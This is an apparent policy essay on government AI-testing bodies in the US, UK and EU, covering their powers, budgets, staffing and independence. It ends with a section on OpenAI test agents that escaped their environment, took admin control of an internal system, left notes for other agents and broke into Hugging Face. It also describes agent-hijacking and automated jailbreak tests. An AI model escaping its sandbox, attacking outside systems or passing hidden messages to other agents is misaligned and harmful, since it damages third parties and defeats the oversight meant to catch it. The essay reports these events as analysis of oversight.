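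Defenders of hiring from the companies reply that governments can't find the expertise elsewhere. Von Knebel himself writes that it is concentrated almost entirely in the private sector, and concludes that regulators can't avoid dealing with industry. A government could refuse to employ anyone with such a background. The White House reportedly forced out Collin Burns as head of the American testing centre after realising that he had worked for Anthropic (Financial Express, *Who is Chris Fall?*). His removal ended one conflict of interest, but the centre also lost someone who may know a company's weak points.

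The reply is strongest for knowledge of how to build models, since few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model. It is much weaker for testing, because universities, intelligence agencies and security firms have people who can learn to examine a model, and UK AISI has hired many of its staff from such places. A government therefore needs some former company employees, but it doesn't have to let them run everything.

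Someone who has worked on safety at OpenAI may be too sympathetic to old colleagues, which is one kind of capture, but can also reduce another kind, because they are more likely to notice when a company has left something out of its evidence. A ban on joining a company soon after leaving the institute would make it harder for staff to trade favours for jobs, though von Knebel warns that such bans discourage good applicants. Employing people from several competing companies, along with specialists who have worked for none of them, would at least make it less likely that all the staff overlooked the same problems.

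## The American testing centre and the decisions of 2026

Most of the leading AI companies are American, but the US government's testing centre is smaller than Britain's and seems to have less influence. In June 2026 the government restricted access to two Anthropic models on national security grounds, and its own senior officials later pressed it to restore access. The centre's staff knew how to test such models and had apparently just done so, but there is little sign that their results affected what happened.

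### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented this as a break with "censorship and regulations", but according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the centre's main work stayed more or less the same.

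CAISI got its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an order that Trump signed in late September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reports that he thinks AI merely has a branding problem. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* notes that the order applies the new term to the same technologies that federal law already calls AI, so it doesn't refer to superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

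NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also checks foreign models for backdoors, helps industry write voluntary standards and coordinates testing with other agencies. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This last duty gives the centre a reason to want American models to look safe, even though it also tests them.

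None of these duties gives the centre power over a company. Its access to models comes from the agreements, which NIST (2026) described in a March presentation. Staff can use models before and after release, and the companies waive their terms of service so testers can attack the safeguards. The centre shares its results with the companies in confidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden years. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports newer agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

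### What its tests can show

One of the centre's tests concerns *agent hijacking*. For example, an AI assistant reading someone's email might follow hidden instructions in one message and send that person's files to a stranger. The centre built a copy of Google's office software, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, and tested how easily attackers could hijack an agent working in it.

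The centre also has a program that uses an evolutionary method to search for attacks automatically. It tries many attacks, keeps the ones that work best, varies them and tries again. The centre can then measure how much effort it takes to break each model. A fixed list of known attacks often makes a model look safer than it would be against someone who keeps adapting.

The centre's staff can also compare models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), they judged this Chinese model to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its cyber abilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. This is consistent with UK AISI's estimate of a four- to seven-month lag in cyber abilities, so readers don't have to rely on either government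 alone. In its summary of the assessment, NIST (2026) warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist ordinary attacks well.

The centre's record on American models looks weaker. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the documents published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI's testers may have been less thorough or had less time. But they may have found weaknesses that stayed confidential, so these documents alone don't show which team was better.

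### What the centre can afford

Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the centre's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years.

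Comparisons with Britain seem to conflict. Transformer said in July that UK AISI had almost six times as much money as the American centre. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put the American allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget. Dividing UK AISI's core budgets for 2025/26 and for the years after it by the two American figures gives these ratios:

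| British budget | Compared with $10 million | Compared with $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million (about $88 million) | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million (about $80 million) | 8.0 times | 5.3 times |

Transformer probably compared the older British budget with the American total including the loan, while the Associated Press probably compared the newer British budget with the American appropriation alone. If Britain spreads the extra money it announced in October over three years, its institute will have about 13 times the American appropriation.

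The difference in staff is smaller. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many people. If the same ratio applies to technical staff, the American centre has only around 30. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions, and Transformer describes the team as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But the centre's appropriation is less than the value of the shares that seven average OpenAI employees received in 2025.

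The centre can skip much of the usual federal hiring process. In a job notice, NIST says it has "a severe shortage of candidates" for this kind of work. This allows it to use *direct-hire authority*, which lets managers appoint a qualified person without ranking applicants or giving veterans the usual preference. The appointment can be extended for up to four years. New staff may have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose their jobs unless someone certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. That rule might make a tester reluctant to report something her superiors don't want to hear.

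More than a few people could do the job, so the "shortage" is probably of qualified people who will accept government pay. The more senior of two advertised grades requires a year of advanced experience in machine learning or software engineering, including designing research methods or systems and leading technical projects. Neither grade requires having trained a frontier model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House hearing in July that such experts could easily earn more in private companies. He wants them to join for "tours of duty". Smith (2026) reported in March, in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, that the centre had also advertised for them more widely.

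### A director removed and reports halted

In April 2026 Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director and lost the post after four days. Accounts agree that the White House pushed him out, but the evidence about its motive is weaker. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says only that some unnamed officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic.

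Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him. In May, Fall said that independent and rigorous measurement was essential for understanding frontier AI, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026). That month the Commerce Department removed the announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website. The department gave no explanation, but unnamed people told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI.

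Trump signed that order on 2 June. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how it is meant to work:

1. National security agencies, with CAISI's help, develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks.
2. They use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers of those models can give the government up to 30 days of access before release, though the order doesn't force them to.

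About a week later, according to the Journal's unnamed sources, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. Some officials thought that Cairncross was trying to gain control of model testing and that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The government has good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A published test could reveal what it knows about attacking computer networks, and developers could train their models to pass the test. But the government can keep the questions secret and still publish the scores, as CAISI did when it reported DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on a private programming test. Outsiders can learn something useful from such a score, even if they can't repeat the test.

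NIST still released the assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, and its list of recent publications includes guidance, issued under the CAISSI name, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The Associated Press therefore slightly overstates the change when it says that the centre has stopped publishing its research. But the public can't learn how safe the newest American models are from a report on a Chinese model and general advice to developers.

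### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

In mid-June the government restricted Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Asia Society says the order relied on export-control law and barred "foreign nationals" from using Fable 5. The stated concern was that foreign adversaries or other groups might *jailbreak* the model, that is, trick it into ignoring its safeguards. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article mainly about GLM-5.2, says the restriction limited both models to citizens and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5.

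Transformer gives the most detailed account of who did what, partly by drawing on Politico's reporting:

| Part of the process | Who took part |
|---|---|
| Testing the model | CAISI, apparently, a few days before the model went offline |
| Receiving a briefing on its abilities | Fall, reportedly |
| Discussing the first response | Seven officials, none of them from CAISI |
| Issuing the order | The Commerce Department |
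| Competing to influence the decision | Mainly former AI czar David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders |
| Holding technical talks with Anthropic | Fall and other officials, on the following Monday |
| Pressing the department to reopen access | Bessent and Wiles |

The seven officials included Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security. The other three worked at the White House. Even Lutnick, whose department issued the order, seems to have had less influence over it than Sacks, Wiles and Bessent.

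The reversal also appears to have come from political pressure. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another White House economic official, Ryan Baasch, continued to push for terms closer to what Sacks and the industry wanted. Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. It says the centre also had only a minor role when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

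This conclusion is plausible, but not certain. Fall met Anthropic during the debate over the restrictions, and those technical talks could have produced a fix that made the officials more willing to reopen access. His staff's results may also have reached Bessent or Wiles in private. Without the test reports or a record of the discussions, outsiders can't tell what the tests found or whether different results would have changed the officials' decisions.

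The tests could not have settled the whole decision. They can show how hard a model is to jailbreak and how much it would then help an attacker, but not whether barring foreigners would keep attackers out, since a foreign spy might use an American's account. They also can't show whether the extra security is worth the harm to Anthropic and to friendly countries. Elected officials and the people they appoint have to make that judgement, so they were not wrong to take the decision themselves.

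Still, they had good reason to look closely at the evidence. CAISI's later assessment suggested that GLM-5.2, a freely available Chinese model, was only about four months behind an American one in cyber abilities. Mythos was more advanced than the American model in that comparison, so its lead was probably longer. But if that lead was likely to last months rather than years, so was the benefit of keeping foreigners from using Mythos. The restriction could also do lasting harm. Asia Society suggests that it may have pushed foreign companies to consider Chinese open-weight models, which Washington can't switch off.

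The episode is nearly the opposite of dependence on experts. A small group of experts had relevant knowledge, but the officials could act without it, and the experts did not control the decision, whatever its merits.

### Why expertise did not bring authority

CAISI has more people who know how to evaluate frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it can only make recommendations. Security agencies have more political influence, but their main work is defending networks, gathering intelligence and judging threats. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap". No agency clearly decides when a model needs government review before release.

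The government does have some other experts. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, has worked with national laboratories to test Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a top-secret setting. According to Expansión, American media reported that the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, was testing Mythos in May. CAISI also chairs a taskforce that brings these agencies together with health and defence specialists. Officials who distrust CAISI's answer could therefore get a second opinion on at least some dangers.

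Officials can also find legal powers when they want them. No law gives the federal government a general power to approve frontier models, but the Commerce Department used export rules to restrict Fable. Powers meant for other purposes are a poor substitute for a regular procedure, because they don't require officials to consult the testers first or explain how the evidence led to the decision.

China has a similar gap, according to Asia Society. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires security assessments before companies can offer generative AI to the public, a power CAISI lacks. But it focuses mainly on online content and data, and no Chinese agency combines broad authority with specialist knowledge of frontier risks. Much of that knowledge is at organisations such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025. The laboratory belongs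 to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which does no testing itself, although several of its members do. These technical bodies also seem to lack CAISI's close links with security agencies. This is one think tank's interpretation of a secretive system, but it suggests that having a good testing team isn't enough to give that team a say in decisions, even in a country with much stronger controls on AI companies.

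### Moving closer to the White House

Fall resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports had stopped.

In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names four leaders: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. None comes from CAISSI. The force reports to Trump and Wiles and has 120 days to develop recommendations.

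A week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from the news website The Information about a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. An unnamed Commerce official said that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross already had a role in running CAISI when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

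The Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two anonymous former government officials and didn't say which office. This may be the same change that The Information described, so the two stories don't prove that the three officials had formally moved.

Critics fear that the White House will change or suppress findings to help the AI industry. They have some grounds, since the administration has already removed a director and stopped the centre from publishing most of its assessments. But pressure could also come from the other side, because Cairncross and Bessent want security to count for more, while Sacks has warned that strict testing might slow releases. An official worried about cyber attacks might overstate a finding that one worried about growth would play down. Informal reporting makes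 either kind of interference harder to detect, because there may be no clear record of who asked for a change.

Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Their view is reasonable given the June decision, in which the people who mattered were those who could reach the president. In Britain, too, according to Transformer, the links UK AISI's leaders had with the prime minister and the intelligence agencies helped it influence other parts of government.

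But UK AISI could still publish findings about the models it tested, so a testing body can have influence and still report publicly. If the American centre has about 30 technical staff, moving three senior people to policy work would take away a tenth of them, and probably more than a tenth of its experience. I think the arrangement would be an improvement only if those officials could advise the White House while their colleagues kept testing models and publishing results the White House might not like.

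OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibility. The company could well prefer dealing with a civilian centre it knows to security officials, who could disrupt companies' release plans if they considered a model risky, according to the Journal. OpenAI's support is therefore only weak evidence that CAISI does its job well.

### What Congress has proposed

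Congress has not set out the centre's present duties in law, so an administration can change them fairly easily, along with the centre's name and leadership. The AI Security and Innovation Act, apparently H.R. 9363, would give the centre a legal basis and $20 million a year. It would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more powers.

The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. It had not become law by late July, and in November the centre's allocation was still $10 million. Even if the bill passes, the extra money isn't guaranteed, because Congress normally authorises spending in one law and provides the money in another.

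Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored the bill, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million, and both reasons may have mattered. Kratsios, one of the officials who may supervise the centre, has also said publicly that it would benefit from more resources.

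Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the centre, make it a Commerce Department office outside NIST, and have it license private auditors. By July they had not introduced it as a bill. Most Democrats thought a provision overriding state laws went too far, and the sponsors were trying to pass parts of the proposal separately. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's aim of promoting business can conflict with testing products for danger.

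The smaller bill would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre or quietly change its purpose. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects it to let the centre do what it already does, but "maybe a little bit better". More money could pay for more testers and computing power, and a legal basis might make testers easier to recruit. But unless Congress also gives the centre new powers, companies could still refuse to share their models, and the next officials to restrict a model could still ignore the centre's test results.

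## The European Union's enforcement unit and its powers

In the European Union, unlike in Britain or the United States, developers must now cooperate with the government's testers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, order changes and fine its developer. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. But the unit that oversees the most capable models has only about 40 staff, so Europe is a good place to see whether legal powers can make up for a shortage of experts.

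### What the Commission can demand

Until August the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, by May 2026 OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but the Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos after four or five meetings with the company about it. Before enforcement began, an official told MLex that larger developers had been hesitant to share information.

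The main powers come from three articles of the AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*:

1. **Information.** The Commission can request the documents that the Act obliges a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying.
2. **Evaluation.** If that information is insufficient, the AI Office can test the model or the Commission can appoint outside experts to do so. They can also test a model to investigate a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example from biological weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control. The office must first consult a board with one representative from each member state.
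3. **Measures.** The Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Mondaq reports that the same ceiling applies if a developer ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation.

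The European Commission can ask for deeper access than any auditor in the blind audit had. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what it can request, including the weights, the source code, the computers that run the model, and any access that the developer's own employees have. The developer also can't slow the connection so much that proper testing becomes impossible. These rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

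The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the tests. If its examiners tried 500 prompts about a dangerous virus and the developer could read them, the developer could train the model to refuse those prompts and close variants. The model would then do much better on a second test, but it might still help a real attacker who phrased things differently.

The Commission can tell a developer to produce missing documents without testing anything. But under Article 93, it can order stronger safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so it needs people who can carry out that evaluation. It can act faster, by temporarily keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the law.

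In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says technical discussions with developers are usually its first choice, and that it may use its formal powers if those discussions aren't sufficient. It also says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The powers may still have changed the discussions, because a developer that refuses to answer an informal question can now expect a formal one.

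### Making developers do more of the work

Under the AI Act, developers do much of the work of finding out what a model can do, which a testing body without legal powers has to do itself. The European Commission explains that the developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from cyber attacks and keep technical documentation. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should submit their incident reports, a framework for managing risks and a report on each model.

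Suppose a new model might help someone make a dangerous virus. The developer has to test for this, including by trying to get around the model's safeguards, and then explain in a report what it found and what it did about it. An official reading the report needs only interactional expertise to ask whether virologists graded the answers, whether the testers used a version without safeguards, and how many attempts they made.

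It makes sense to give the developer this work because it has the model first, knows how it trained it and owns the computers needed to run it. Most leading developers have also agreed on a format for the evidence by signing a voluntary code of practice. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign at all. Meta must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

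Only part of the burden of proof shifts to the developer, however. A drug company has to convince a regulator before it can sell a new drug, so weak evidence keeps the drug off the market. The AI Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before release. If the developer's evidence is weak, the model stays on sale unless the Commission notices and acts.

To impose a fine, the Commission must prove that the developer broke the law intentionally or negligently. It must also send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can inspect the evidence. The developer must supply the evidence about its model, but the Commission must prove that the evidence or the developer's conduct does not meet the law's requirements.

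### How many people work on this

Reports of the unit's size differ partly because they count different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | A Commission official, in Soares, July 2026 | The whole AI Office, which has six units |
| 38 | The same official | The AI safety unit, which oversees the most capable models |
| 34 | The same official | The regulation and compliance unit |
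| 36 | Stan, July 2026 | The AI safety unit |
| 37 | tportal, relaying Politico | The AI safety unit |
| Over 40 | Henna Virkkunen, before August 2026 | The AI safety unit |
| About 35 | Chloé Touzet of the organisation SaferAI | People working on enforcement |
| 38 more | The Commission's proposal | New posts that depend on the EU's 2027 budget |

Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave her figure in a reply to a member of the European Parliament. Pisonero Hernández reported the reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The other counts of the safety unit come from Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and the Croatian news site tportal. The counts may differ because a few people joined or left. The figure of 145 includes people who promote AI research and innovation, so it is a poor guide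 to how many people supervise companies. An opinion article in European Business Review made a similar complaint about an earlier count.

The 38 additional posts are easy to misread, partly because the unit already had 38 people. On 31 July, AP reported that the EU was expanding the office with 38 people "who will begin monitoring AI companies". But Soares had reported a day earlier that the Commission had only proposed the posts and still needed money for them in the 2027 budget. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced the start of enforcement, does not mention them.

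Even if the Commission gets all 38 posts and gives them all to the safety unit, the unit will have about 76 people. That is less than half the 160 staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommended as a minimum for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Researchers and campaigners also sent the Commission an open letter before enforcement began. As Soares describes it, the letter mainly urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve", though people sometimes attribute staffing demands like Pour Demain's to it.

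Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If so, the unit probably has about as many technical experts as the American testing centre and far fewer than the British institute, which has over 100. Unlike the American and British testers, the safety unit also has to prepare legal cases, though the 34 people in the regulation and compliance unit presumably do much of that work.

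### Vacancies and pay

The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, managed it in the meantime. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to lead it. He is a long-serving official who had worked on telecoms policy, mobile roaming prices and technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but, according to tportal, no direct experience of AI safety.

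That may matter less than it seems, because the head of a regulatory unit has to know how to get a decision through the Commission, and Delescluse can rely on others for technical advice. Simon Möller, who leads the AI safety work, came from Google. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also names Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who came from UK AISI. But a technical team could struggle if its manager can't tell which of two disagreeing experts is right.

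The office also took a long time to find a lead scientific adviser. The post was still empty in May 2025, when the Commission said it would prefer a European, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission had reason to be careful, because in 2023 its choice for chief competition economist, the American Fiona Scott Morton, withdrew after critics including the French president objected to her nationality. But preferring a European reduces the number of candidates in a field where many of the best-known experts work in America.

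By the end of July 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. The European Commission describes him as an expert on the safety, verification and control of systems that use AI, and says he will support its model testing.

As in Britain, pay is another obstacle. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission needs to offer competitive pay and secure contracts. Some people have already left, including Wout Schellaert, who tested models for OpenAI as a contractor in 2023 and joined the Commission in early 2025. Each departure from the 38-person unit removes almost 3% of its staff and possibly the only person who knows a particular subject well.

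### Borrowing outside experts

The Act gives the Commission several ways to use outside experts. The largest group is the scientific panel, which has 60 independent members and had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. The panel has more members than the safety unit has staff, but they are advisers rather than full-time examiners.

The panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert*, a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk, and the office can respond by evaluating the model. A rule reproduced in RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* also lets the panel ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The panel must give reasons, and the information must be necessary for its work.

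These powers make the office less dependent on its own staff. Suppose the safety unit has nobody who specialises in manipulation, and a psychologist on the panel finds signs that a model is unusually good at pressuring people. She can persuade the panel to raise an alert without waiting for an official to notice the problem. But the Commission doesn't have to act on the alert, and until it acts she may have only public access to the model.

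The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model. It can also advertise for other experts, keep a list of those it approves, or buy evaluations through its normal procurement rules. An earlier Commission tender for technical help with AI safety devoted one part to testing the safety and security of AI agents. The tender is evidence of what the office wanted to buy, but not of whether the contractors have delivered working tests.

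Outside evaluators must be independent of AI companies and declare their interests. To judge their independence, the Commission must consider shared owners, managers, staff or resources; earlier work for the Commission; and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The developer under examination can object to an evaluator, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly proves that the evaluator doesn't meet the requirements.

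If a firm tested a model for OpenAI eight months ago and now wants to evaluate one from Google, the Commission must take the old contract into account, but the 12-month rule doesn't automatically exclude the firm. This flexibility is probably unavoidable, because there are so few qualified auditors that a strict ban could leave the Commission with evaluators who are independent but not very good.

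The regulation's article on evaluators requires them to remain independent during their appointment and keep secrets afterwards, but it doesn't require them to report a later job with the developer. By contrast, if a developer's outside lawyer or technical expert sees confidential evidence and takes a job with that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation, both the expert and the developer must tell the Commission.

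### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. It sent the first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers, so he was in a good position to know. Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right. Mondaq's date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote that weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

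One set of requests concerned safety and security, including independent outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other concerned copyright and the summaries of training data that developers must publish. Mondaq says that more than 30 companies received the second set because they had published no such summary and hadn't taken part in informal discussions. Other reports give 30 as the total for both sets, so it isn't clear how many companies had to answer the safety questions.

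Mätzler writes that the document was titled "Simple request for information", and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The title could mislead a reader of the Act. According to Mondaq, companies needn't answer a "simple" request about an AI *system*, such as a chatbot built on a model. But a developer that ignores a request about the general-purpose *model* risks a fine.

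A small unit can learn a lot from good answers, though some questions require more than documents:

| Subject | What officials could judge from the reply | What the reply can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluations | Who tested the model, for how long, with what access, and what the developer changed afterwards | Whether the evaluators missed a dangerous ability |
| Security | Who can copy the weights, and whether the developer records their access | Whether a skilled attacker could still steal them |
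| Monitoring after release | How the developer looks for misuse, and how quickly it has reacted | How much misuse it has failed to notice |
| Training data | Whether a summary exists and covers the required subjects | Whether the developer left something out |

The most useful replies from companies would include original records as well as conclusions. An official can learn very little from the statement "External experts found no serious risk." With the experts' full report, their contract and a sample of the model's answers, the official could check whether the company gave the experts enough time and whether their conclusion follows from the results.

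The requests came after several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, including the Hugging Face breach, which fell partly outside the Act. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on what companies told it.

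In October the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies to its requests for information. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies were involved, some of them Chinese, and that Virkkunen considered the EU's tools sufficient. The Commission had not published the companies' names, though cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. A request doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach, so the first round mainly shows that the unit could question many companies at once, and it's not yet clear from this how well the unit can judge their answers.

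### Can legal powers make up for a small staff?

Tax offices require companies to keep records, but they check only a sample of accounts and punish companies that lie. The AI Office could do something similar. Suppose a developer submits 2,000 test conversations and has wrongly marked 5% of them as harmless. If officials regrade 100 chosen at random, they have an over 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 64%.

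The unit also doesn't have to treat every company equally. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Employees can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. These reports and complaints give the office information its own staff would have trouble finding.

The objection is that all of this works only if the unit can recognise a bad answer. Regrading conversations will not reveal a test that the developer should have run but didn't. A fine is also a weak deterrent if the company doesn't expect to get caught. Suppose hiding a bad result would save a developer €200 million by avoiding a delay, and the fine would be €600 million. A developer that cares only about money will be honest only if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above one in three. If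 the unit can't test the model, the chance might be much lower.

Testing also takes time. If a thorough evaluation took six people two months, and half of the unit's 38 staff did nothing else, they could form three teams and complete 18 evaluations a year. That might cover the most important releases from a few leading developers, but it would not cover every version of every model from more than 30 companies. Outside experts could increase the number, but Commission staff would still have to choose them and understand their reports.

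I think the first view is mostly right about the number of staff, and the second about their skills. The Commission only needs enough good people to test some answers without warning, so that companies take care with all of them. A team of 40 could do that if it had suitable computers and reliable contractors, and kept its best people.

Legal powers are much less useful when a developer is honest but mistaken. Delescluse has said the Commission can make companies use state-of-the-art methods to evaluate their models, but those methods can't yet rule out that a model has a hidden aim or guarantee that it behaves the same way outside a test. A developer could hand over every record it has and still be wrong about its model. The Commission's access to the weights would then help only if its examiners, or someone they could hire, knew how to find what the developer's staff had missed.

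## Who could explain the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents had done it. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small outside team then each tried to work out what had happened. They had different records, so the breach is a good test of who can establish what an AI system did and why.

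### From the attack to the reports

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a *flag*. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's technical report supplies most of these dates:

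| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in one of OpenAI's internal systems |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run but decide they needn't stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have gained administrator control of the same system. They rebuild it, and testing resumes two days later |
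| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affects its data |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible, and says so publicly the next day |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside team publish separate reports |

The discovery on 20 July was partly luck. An alert the day before concerned agents misusing OpenAI's own systems, and nobody connected it with Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face's own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.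 The companies recognised the match only when they compared Hugging Face's records of the attack with OpenAI's records of the agents, and that comparison didn't require anyone to know how to train a model.

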